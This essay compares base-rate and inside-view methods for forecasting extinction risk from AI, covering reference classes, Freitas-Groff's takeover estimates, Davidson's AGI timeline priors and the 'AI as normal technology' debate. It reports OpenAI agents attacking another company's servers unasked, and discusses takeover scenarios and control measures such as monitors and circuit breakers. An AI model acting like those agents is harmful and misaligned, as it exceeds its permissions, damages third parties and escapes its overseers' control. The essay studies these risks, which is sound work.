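# Base Rates or Inside-View Reasoning: How to Forecast Risk from AI

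## Two ways to forecast, and why AI strains both

There are two main ways to estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Forecasters who take the outside view count how often similar past cases, such as earlier powerful technologies, ended in disaster. Those who take the inside view start from AI itself (how companies build it, what it can do, what goals it might develop) and reason forward to what would probably happen. The two methods often give very different numbers, and much of the public argument is about which to trust.

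The argument intensified on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned publicly and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), soon backed him in a post reproduced in Gary Marcus's *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but did not explain how he reached that figure. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the estimate "not unreasonable" on British television, according to Philip Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

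On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Ben Berkowitz (2026) reported a similar call from OpenAI's Sam Altman in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Amodei's forecast was narrower than Hubinger's. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and of doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He used inside-view reasoning. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's servers without being asked to. Amodei imagined a swarm with the same faults and more ability, and noted that AI was already speeding up its own development.

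Sceptics reply that no technology has ever caused human extinction, and that people have predicted the end many times. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, by the political scientist John Mueller (2026), lists some of these predictions. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, saw the world "moving ineluctably towards a third world war". *AI alarmism is all too human*, by the columnist George Pitcher (2026), makes a similar complaint about the history of technology.

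The count of technologies that have wiped out humanity is separate from Mueller's count of failed predictions. The first count is zero, but this is weaker evidence than an ordinary run of safe outcomes, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Survivors could have recorded the outcomes in Mueller's count, since most of his cases concern wars that would have left some people alive. Mueller also writes that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists who said 10% can announce that they were 90% right. He is correct, but a sceptic who says 1% is equally hard to prove wrong, because one event cannot show whether a probability was well chosen.

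Some sceptics reach low estimates through inside-view reasoning rather than by counting past cases. Marcus objects that nobody has shown in convincing detail how a superintelligent machine with bad motives would kill everyone. Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects an AI that powerful to be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and people to have other strong AIs on their side if it did not. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, was still disputing the matter in late November with the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Alex Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, writes that no one knows how reasonable such fears are.

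### The curriculum team

The standard case for the outside view is a story the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told about himself, which Bent Flyvbjerg retells in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum for a new high-school subject in Israel. Each member wrote down how many months the job would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30. Then somebody asked the team's expert in curriculum development how much longer similar teams had needed from the same stage. He said that about 40% had given up, and that he could not recall any of the others finishing in under seven years or taking more than ten. He thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

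The expert learned nothing new between his two answers. He already knew about the earlier teams when he filled in his slip, but he hadn't thought to consider them. Forecasters call those teams a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can help predict it. The 40% is a base rate, the share of cases in the class that had a particular outcome.

The planning fallacy, named by Kahneman and his colleagues, is people's tendency to underestimate the cost, duration and risk of their own plans and overestimate the benefits. Flyvbjerg reports an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of the others in their subject. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and then rated themselves 20% lower. They were still overconfident, but being reminded of what they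 already knew made them less so.

His own data come from public works. Forecasts of cost missed by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, and they had not improved over 70 years of records. If bad data or bad models were the cause, the errors should scatter around zero and shrink as methods get better. They did neither, so Flyvbjerg blames optimism, and also deliberate lowballing by people who want approval for their project. His remedy has three steps:

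1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

The remedy helps, but its estimates can still be far too low. In 2004, a planned tram line in Edinburgh had a budget of £320 million. Consultants who applied Flyvbjerg's method said that an 80% chance of staying within budget would require £400 million, and warned that even this was probably too low. The line opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices.

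Flyvbjerg acknowledges that reference class forecasting may miss extreme outcomes, which he defines as those "outside all historical precedents", because it relies on precedent. He also concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He thinks the method works best on projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology. Human extinction through AI is very far from that case.

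The planning fallacy is also hard to use against Hubinger, because the research shows that people are too hopeful about their own plans, not that they exaggerate distant dangers. If it applies to anyone in the AI dispute, it applies first to the companies, which have plans for making their systems safe and badly want those plans to work. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is an estimate of how much a team will get done by a certain date, and Kahneman's colleagues were wrong by years when they made an estimate of that kind.

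### Choosing the class

Even where precedents exist, a forecaster has to choose among them. To estimate the probability that a particular aircraft will crash, you could use the crash rate for all aircraft, for this make, or for the planes this airline has flown in the last ten years. The aircraft belongs to all of these classes, and their rates differ. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class, and the logician John Venn had described it as early as 1876. A narrower class holds aircraft more like yours, but fewer of them, and at some point there are too few to give a reliable rate. An airline that has gone ten years without a crash has a crash rate of zero for that period, but its next flight still carries some risk.

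The philosopher James Franklin has proposed solving this problem by grouping cases according to the features that correlate with the outcome. For aircraft crashes, these would include the make, if some makes crash more often than others, but not the colour of the seats. This method works for aircraft because some of them do crash. But no technology has ever caused human extinction, so the historical record can't show which features make a technology more likely to do so. People have to settle that by argument, and arguing about which features of AI would make it deadly or harmless is already inside-view reasoning. Researchers have still calculated base rates for AI from several different classes, and each calculation depends on a judgement about which features matter.

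People who argue that AI does not belong with earlier technologies often cite two features. The first is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. If it holds, a capable AI could become dangerous even if nobody gave it a harmful goal. The second is self-replication. A replicator makes copies of itself that can make further copies, as a virus does. If AI systems become replicators, a failure in one could spread and grow, unlike the collapse of a bridge.

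But the inside view is short of evidence too. Kahneman's team was doing a familiar sort of work and included an expert, yet its forecast was off by a factor of three or more. Anyone who reasons about an AI far more capable than people is describing something nobody has yet observed, using a theory that nobody can test on the most important case until such an AI exists.

### The quarrel over the phrase

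Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued that a lack of precedent counts against the outside view. He was responding to the claim that because no one has ever seen an AGI takeoff, any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of what people can do, and a takeoff is a rapid improvement beyond that level.) Kokotajlo thought the claim was "exactly backwards", because past cases would be a far better guide if the world had already been through many takeoffs.

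Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, argues in his essay "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter" that people use the phrase "outside view" to end discussions. A speaker picks a reference class, takes a forecast from it, and dismisses any argument that AI is different as the self-flattery of people who think their own project is special. But the other side can pick a reference class too. The record looks reassuring if AI is grouped with past technologies, but if it is grouped with the arrivals of more capable species, the record looks much worse for those who were there first. Forecasters call this kind of dispute reference class tennis, and the outside view can't settle it because both sides are using it.

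Yudkowsky later proposed a stricter test for using the outside view. He said that in the experiments that favour it, the new case was of the same kind as the old ones, as when you predict how late you will be with this year's Christmas presents from how late you were in other years. Under his test, if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, you are making an analogy and should call it that. Another forecaster answered that the difference is one of degree, because assuming that next Christmas will resemble the last ten is also a judgement, though a much easier one. That seems right, but the easy dismissals of AI risk still depend on a hard judgement. The reply also limits Yudkowsky's test, because whether AI differs from the steam engine more than the steam engine differs from a vaccine depends on which features you compare.

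Kokotajlo's own critique, from 2021, was that the term had swollen until it meant very little. He listed what he had heard people call the outside view. Reference classes were there, but so were:

- extending a trend;
- averaging the results of several methods;
- deferring to experts or to the crowd;
- adjusting for a suspected bias;
- distrusting an idea because it sounds weird;
- citing a prior, meaning the probability someone assigns before looking at the evidence in question, even when it came from gut feeling.

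His list for the inside view was just as mixed, and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both lists. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class at all. He didn't object to most of the practices. But Kahneman's experiments and the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments had given one method a good reputation, and it bothered him that people were using that reputation to support hunches. He wanted forecasters to drop both terms and say what they were doing.

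A fellow researcher disagreed. He argued that most items on the list are versions of reasoning from statistics or from classes of similar cases, the kind of reasoning Tetlock studied, so only a few uses of the term needed to be dropped. He thought that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would remove most of the harm. He also feared that people who give up a poor outside view may well fall back on a worse inside view.

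The researcher gave the example of people who had argued that AI reached roughly the intelligence of an insect at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should follow once computers matched the human brain. He pointed out that experts had formed this impression before. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the machines of his day to insects in his book *Mind Children*, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that AI had reached about insect level in the 1970s. If experts tend to think the machines of their own time are like insects, another such comparison is weak evidence. Another participant objected that Bostrom's line was probably a quip and that Moravec may have meant only a few simple behaviours. The researcher conceded that the more carefully people now made the comparison, the less those old cases should count against it.

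Kokotajlo is right about the wording, at least for AI. Tetlock's results come from questions about world events that resolved fairly soon, and forecasters' records on AI have to be judged separately. His results are a good reason to distrust one's own long chains of reasoning, but not a reason to trust whatever reference class comes to mind first. Still, the method, whatever one calls it, worked fairly well in the insect exchange, because somebody named a class and listed its members, and other people could then strike some of them out.

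Mueller chose the forecasts on his list because they failed, so the list cannot give a failure rate. Most of them are forecasts of war by politicians, writers and scholars, whereas Hubinger was forecasting the effects of a technology he helps to build. A closer reference class would be warnings about thinking machines from people who understood them, and Veiga mentions two early ones. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. Neither prediction has come true, but neither had a deadline, so nobody can yet count them as failures.

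## Base rates from past technologies, species and hazards

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk implied by each of six reference classes that superhuman AI might belong to. As far as he knew, nobody had tried this before. He calls the work rough and non-academic, and he wants people to adjust his figures for other arguments before relying on them.

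He estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction, meaning nobody is left, and the share of the resources now available to people that AI would come to control, which he calls takeover. He thinks the risk of existential catastrophe lies between the two. Extinction leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, while takeover includes futures in which AI controls a great deal and people are better off for it.

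Depending on how he combined the classes, the chance of extinction by 2070 came out anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and AI's share of present human resources anywhere between 5% and 60%. Five of the six classes bear on extinction. These are his figures for the first fifty years of superhuman AI:

| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
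| Newly dominant species | Other species that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Known hazards | Estimated chance that a threat kills everyone | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Inventions that could have caused extinction and did not | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Reported incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Recalls, withdrawals and deaths | 2 in 10 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |

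The sixth class is governments and corporations, which he treats as minds more capable than any one person. Government spending is 44% of US GDP, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. He got averages of roughly 16% to 26% for takeover from measures like these, humanity's use of half the world's land, and forecasts of how much work machines could automate.

Those numbers are less alarming than the word "takeover" suggests. In the discussion under the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff explained that he was estimating how much of civilisation's future value will depend on what AI systems do, and that people might still decide what the systems do. He loosely guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future. He added that he ultimately believed all of these probabilities were higher than the priors in his report.

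The weights are also his own judgement. He gave the most to newly dominant species, then to known hazards, and far less to the rest. The type of average matters even more. Over fifty years, the ordinary weighted average across the classes is 3.75%, while the geometric mean is 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower. The highest estimates have the most influence on an ordinary average, but a geometric mean works on ratios, so a very small estimate can lower it greatly. For example, if the estimates from two classes are 10% and 0.001%, their ordinary average is about 5% and their geometric mean is about 0.1%. The historical record provides no basis for choosing between the two averages.

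Freitas-Groff's headline is about 2070, but his calculations measure the risk from the moment superhuman AI arrives. To estimate the risk by 2070, a forecaster who expects superhuman AI in 2045 would have to use a shorter period, and one who doubts that it will arrive by 2070 would have to multiply by the chance that it does.

### Mammoths and asteroids

The highest plausible base rates come from what humans did to other animals. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals, such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived, as did two-thirds of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species).

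Freitas-Groff then considers whether humans are the right reference class. Other clever animals have evolved, and as far as he knows none of them caused a wave of extinctions. If the class is the eight living species of great ape, the average share of megafauna species lost to each is about 6% (50% divided by eight). If it is the roughly 450 species of primate, the same extinctions give an average of 0.1%.

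In support of the lower figures, he quotes Joseph Carlsmith, who has estimated AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. In favour of the higher figures, superhuman AI would be the most capable thing on the planet, as humans were and chimpanzees were not. Choosing a divisor means deciding which comparison is better, and that depends on what made humans so destructive.

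Timescale is another difficulty, because the megafauna died out over tens of thousands of years. Taken directly, the record would imply almost no extinctions in the first fifty years. Freitas-Groff combined that estimate with one that measures time by the amount of computation performed. By that measure, AI could perform as much computation in fifty years as all of humanity did up to the end of the megafauna extinctions. The species estimate therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how fast machines will act, which can't be derived from fossils.

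Humans arrived suddenly in the Americas and Australia, where 62% to 80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Eurasia and Africa. Freitas-Groff sees this as a historical analogy for the worry that AI will improve too fast for people to adapt. Invasive mammals seem to have been much less destructive. Each new mammal predator on an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and new herbivores did not raise it.

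One commenter suggested that the other human species would be a closer match, since they lived much as *Homo sapiens* did and so competed for the same things. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that, of about 18 species in the genus, one, the Neanderthals, might have died out because of *Homo sapiens*. That is about 6%, close to his average for animals in general, but he found the evidence too unclear to include. Climate change may explain most of the losses, and some groups interbred with *Homo sapiens*, which he does not count as extinction.

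Estimates for known hazards are far lower. The highest is a 0.056% chance over fifty years of a bioterrorist attack that kills everyone. It assumes that the sizes of attacks follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes attacks rarer by the same factor. Another estimate puts the chance that nuclear war permanently ends civilisation at one in two million a year.

The fifty-year average risk for the species class is more than a thousand times that for the hazard class. Part of this gap arises because the hazard figures include the chance that the attack or impact never happens, whereas the species figures are for a newcomer that has already arrived. Freitas-Groff also calculated the risk given that the event occurs, which averages 0.12% for hazards and 8.9% for species, about seventy times as high.

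He thinks the remaining gap exists because accidents rarely kill everybody. Unlike an asteroid, something with goals might pursue the survivors or take what they need to live. He therefore expects the hazard figures to be too low for AI. But he thinks they could also be too high, because scientists have some evidence that asteroids and plagues could kill everyone, while the case that AI could rests mostly on argument. The historical record doesn't settle whether AI will have goals of its own, which would favor the species class, or be a tool that can go wrong, which would favor the hazards.

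### Eighty-one inventions and no extinctions

Sceptics favour past technologies as a reference class, and none of these has caused human extinction. From a timeline of historic inventions, Freitas-Groff picked out those for which he could tell a story about an extinction-like catastrophe. His lowest estimate corresponds to 81 such inventions. Dividing zero extinctions by 81 gives a risk of exactly zero for the next invention, which nobody should believe, so he needed a prior.

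He used a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about an unknown rate. It has two settings, *a* and *b*, which work like imaginary past cases: *a* disasters and *b* safe outcomes. After *n* real inventions with no disaster, the chance of disaster from the next one is

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Freitas-Groff set both *a* and *b* to 0.5, a common choice known as the Jeffreys prior. With 81 safe inventions, this gives a chance of 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. Another common choice, the uniform prior, sets both to 1, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. It gives 1/83, or about 1.2%, which is twice the risk even though both priors are meant to assume very little.

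Less even-handed priors change the answer far more:

| Prior | Before any evidence | After 9 safe inventions | After 81 safe inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.55% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.012% |

Someone with either of the bottom two priors starts with a 1% estimate of the risk. With Beta(1, 99), they are fairly confident that the true rate is near 1%, so 81 safe inventions only halve their estimate. With Beta(0.01, 0.99), they think inventions of this kind are either almost never fatal or almost always fatal. A few safe ones convince them of the former, and after all 81 their estimate is 45 times lower than it would be with Beta(1, 99). If eight of the 81 inventions had ended in disaster, all four priors would give estimates between 5% and 11%, but with no disasters,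 most of the initial disagreement remains.

The middle column is included because the number of inventions is also disputed. When Freitas-Groff grouped similar inventions into categories, his estimate rose to 5%, which corresponds to nine cases. He got 6.3% with a third method, using the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening to guess how many past ones would have seemed so. The estimate therefore depends about as much on how inventions are grouped as on what happened in history.

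The record is informative even without a prior. If each threatening invention had more than a 5.5% chance of causing extinction, a run of 81 safe ones would have had less than a 1% chance. Counting nine categories instead of 81 individual inventions, the same reasoning only rules out rates above 40%.

But even this ignores that nobody would be left to record an extinction. You should revise your estimate of a rate only if the evidence was more likely under some rates than under others, and anyone who counts past extinctions of humanity will get zero whether the true rate was 0.1% or 30%. On a strict reading, you then learn nothing about the rate from the 81 inventions and are left with your prior, which for Freitas-Groff was 50%. He would probably not accept that figure, which shows how weak the prior was without the data.

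The record of past technologies is probably still some evidence about the risk of human extinction, even though only survivors can examine it. A high extinction rate would have made it less likely that anyone was alive today, so our survival may be some evidence of a low rate, though philosophers disagree about how to use it. Survivors could also have recorded smaller disasters, which a technology that came close to killing everyone would probably have caused. The record is also incomplete, because nuclear weapons still exist and their full effects are not yet known.

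Freitas-Groff thinks these estimates should serve as upper bounds, because they start from 50% and ignore other information, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. The animal record has a clear advantage over this evidence because humans are still alive to count the extinctions of other species, such as mammoths.

### When advanced AI might arrive

Similar arithmetic is more reliable when people can observe either outcome. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, used it in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) to estimate when AGI will arrive. He counted software as AGI only if it cost no more than a person doing the same work. He asks you to imagine that you went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and that each year you learned only how much effort had gone into it and that AGI did not yet exist.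 What chance would you give AGI of arriving by the end of 2036?

The simplest answer uses the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which again assumes a uniform prior. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. After 64 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/66, and the chance of success within 16 years is about 20%. Davidson rejects this rule because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Someone using it in 1956 would have been 91% sure of AGI within ten years, or 99% sure if they had treated each month as a trial.

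He replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, 1/*N*, that he could set by looking at other ambitious projects. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

E(*p*) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Davidson calls *v* the number of virtual successes. It controls how fast failures lower the estimate, and he mostly sets it to 1. With his preferred *N* of 300, the 64 failed years give a yearly chance of 1/364, or about 0.27%, and a chance of about 4% by 2036. The failures change the estimate little if the forecaster expected a long wait from the start. Here they cut the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, compared with 1/2 to 1/66 under Laplace's rule.

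Davidson chose *N* with the help of four reference classes:

- Technologies that a scientific field was explicitly trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the fact that he had picked successes, he got about 1/300.
- Technologies that transformed work and society. These are so rare that he put the first-trial probability below 1/130.
- Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. If the probability were above about 1/100, the same method would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs.
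- Notable mathematical conjectures, of which about one in 170 was resolved in any given year.

He thinks all of these arguments are fairly weak, and he favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each calendar year is a trial. It rises to 8% if a trial is a 1% increase in all the research time ever spent on AI, because the field has grown faster than research in general. It is 15% if a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest system, partly because chips keep getting cheaper and companies were spending much more on them. Davidson combined the three, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100.

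A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial for AGI, let alone give it a probability. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real, because they are a convenient way to spread belief over the total time, research or computing power that AGI might need, and that the results depend far more on his inputs than on this device. That seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but it leaves the inputs as uncertain as before.

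Nearly six years later, the versions of Davidson's model give increasingly different forecasts. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar version at 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036, down from 4.2%. It counts the years since 2020 as six more failures, regardless of the progress made in them, because the model's only evidence is whether AGI exists yet. The computing version's forecast has risen. Davidson's conservative assumption was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but Sam Altman has said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than that.

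Other methods now give much earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that central estimates from prediction markets and models of computing power fall in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of experts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Sarma and colleagues warn that definitions differ and that too few forecasts have come due to check any of the methods. Still, Davidson's 20% probability of AGI by 2100 looks very low beside these estimates. He had said that his method left out evidence about how close AGI was, which some people would consider the most important evidence. He meant others to add it.

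The rate at which human mathematicians resolved conjectures, which Davidson used to help forecast AI, is outdated for a different reason. AI began to change that rate in 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes AI systems solving problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. In May, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded in August that mathematical discovery had probably sped up, though it was hard to measure by how much. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, the source of the original rate, had already warned that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and that especially hard ones may be more famous.

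### Sudden jumps

How abruptly AI improves may matter as much as when it arrives, since gradual progress gives people more time to find and fix faults. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical technology trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The group found ten events that clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress, at the previous pace, all at once (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

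Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example of a sudden jump in technology. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. When they first did so in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners.

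Almost a third of the trends had at least one of these large jumps. Grace treats that as an upper bound because people had suggested many of the trends to her team for their apparent jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and estimated that perhaps 4 of the 50 (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. A commenter who described how AI Impacts had picked its cases thought even 8% might be too high.

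Grace's study included only two AI trends, and both were smooth. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and chess programs improved so evenly that being four years ahead of trend in 2008 was unusual. But across the study's trends, a jump often marked the start of faster growth. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as one of the changes.

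These counts can't be converted into a chance of disaster, because the size of a jump doesn't show how much a technology mattered. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was one of the ten large jumps and lost money for years. Penicillin produced no jump in any measure of syphilis that the team checked. The study does support caution about assuming that AI must improve smoothly. Large jumps are uncommon, but common enough that a forecaster should allow for one.

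### Whether any class will do

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected this approach in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by counting past cases, deducing the answer from a reliable theory, or offering a personal judgement. They argue that none of these methods gives a probability of extinction from AI that a government could justify acting on.

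Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition, and that some cases take more than others. Car insurers who use different past data might disagree about a driver's risk by 20%, which is good enough for their business. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast. No country had left the euro before 2015, but forecasters could still compare a Greek exit with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Extinction by AI is much less like any past event. Researchers have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, and Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

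They make an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size increases, which lets them estimate how often a very large one should strike. Data from nuclear tests and some physics show how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. A tested theory therefore connects the impacts people have seen to one that could cause human extinction. AI has incidents of various sizes but no such theory. In Freitas-Groff's own attempt to extrapolate from AI incidents, none of the curves he tried passed a statistical test of fit, and his estimates ranged from zero to about one in a thousand over fifty years.

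A good track record doesn't solve the problem either, because ordinary forecasts reveal almost nothing about a person's skill with very small probabilities. A forecaster could exaggerate remote dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% sure which is better from their scores, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

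Freitas-Groff had answered part of this the year before, when he discussed reference class tennis. He argued that some of the many possible classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of their results shows roughly what range is reasonable. The results also show what someone has to believe to hold an extreme view. The only class that gave him an extinction risk well above 50% was the loss of megafauna to humans, so a forecaster with a figure that high is relying on that comparison or on an argument that isn't based on past cases. He also thinks the results show that concern about AI risk doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes.

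## The dispute over AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject base rates for extinction, but they use the history of technology to forecast how fast AI will change the economy. They published that forecast in April 2025 as *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. They expect AI to transform economies and societies over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without any technical breakthrough.

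### Four stages

Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to suit. Narayanan and Kapoor think each of these stages has its own causes of delay. Narayanan listed some of them in slides for a World Bank conference, along with ways to measure progress at each stage:

| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
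|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | AI code editors | Systems that can do a task can't do it reliably | Studies of how much users gain |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning to use it, safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

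A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about the later stages. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam for American lawyers. But Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, point out that the exam mostly rewards retrieving memorised information, which language models do well, and leaves out much of what lawyers do.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention, because developers learn from how people use their products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, got better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars similarly improved by repetition, as better software drove in more places and collected more data, but this took over two decades because each version could safely drive only a little more widely than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most high-stakes work to be like driving. Discovering new medicines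 or better economic policies also takes experiments on people, which societies limit.

They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more ambitious tool, which the company Epic made to detect sepsis, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

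Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slower than it looks, even where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Generative AI has spread to adults faster than personal computers, which had reached 20% of them after three years, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers cost far more and that a fair comparison would also count hours of use.

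Electricity is their main historical example. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* describes research by Paul David showing that American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around the dynamo, which dates from the 1870s. The reasons for the delay matter for AI. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* stresses that electrification needed long-distance transmission and finance, and that established manufacturers had already invested in older equipment. Goldfarb's *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies* (2005) studied urban transit, printing and paper making, and found that the long delays came from technical difficulty. Once engineers had worked out how to use electric motors for a particular job, firms generally adopted them quickly.

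If Goldfarb is right, the process took half a century largely because engineers had to solve one problem after another, and an AI that is good at engineering could shorten that stage. Damron's explanation suggests a mixed answer. AI reaches people through computers they already own, so it needs no new grid, but companies still have old software and procedures they are reluctant to replace.

### Whether the two positions are consistent

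A forecaster can consistently use past technologies to predict how AI will spread and deny that any reference class fits human extinction, because the same cases can be good evidence about one outcome and useless for another. Electricity, computers and the internet all spread at measurable speeds, and the delays were mostly due to human factors, such as workers' habits and firms' sunk costs, that still exist today. But there are no past cases of a technology causing human extinction.

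Slow diffusion is reassuring about extinction only if a catastrophe would require wide diffusion first. Narayanan and Kapoor believe something close to this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. That is an inside-view claim about how AI causes harm, so the history of electricity can't confirm it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers without anyone outside OpenAI first having to change a habit or a law.

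Their case for safety is also inside-view reasoning. They distinguish alignment from control, which means placing limits on a system from outside, and they expect companies to rely on control. Auditors can test a system before release, monitors can watch it run, and circuit breakers can stop it if it leaves its permitted range. For example, they argue that email filters and browser warnings protect people from phishing better than trying to build a model that refuses to write deceptive emails, since the same email might be harmless in another setting. They also think that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable, and that much of people's future work will be supervising AI.

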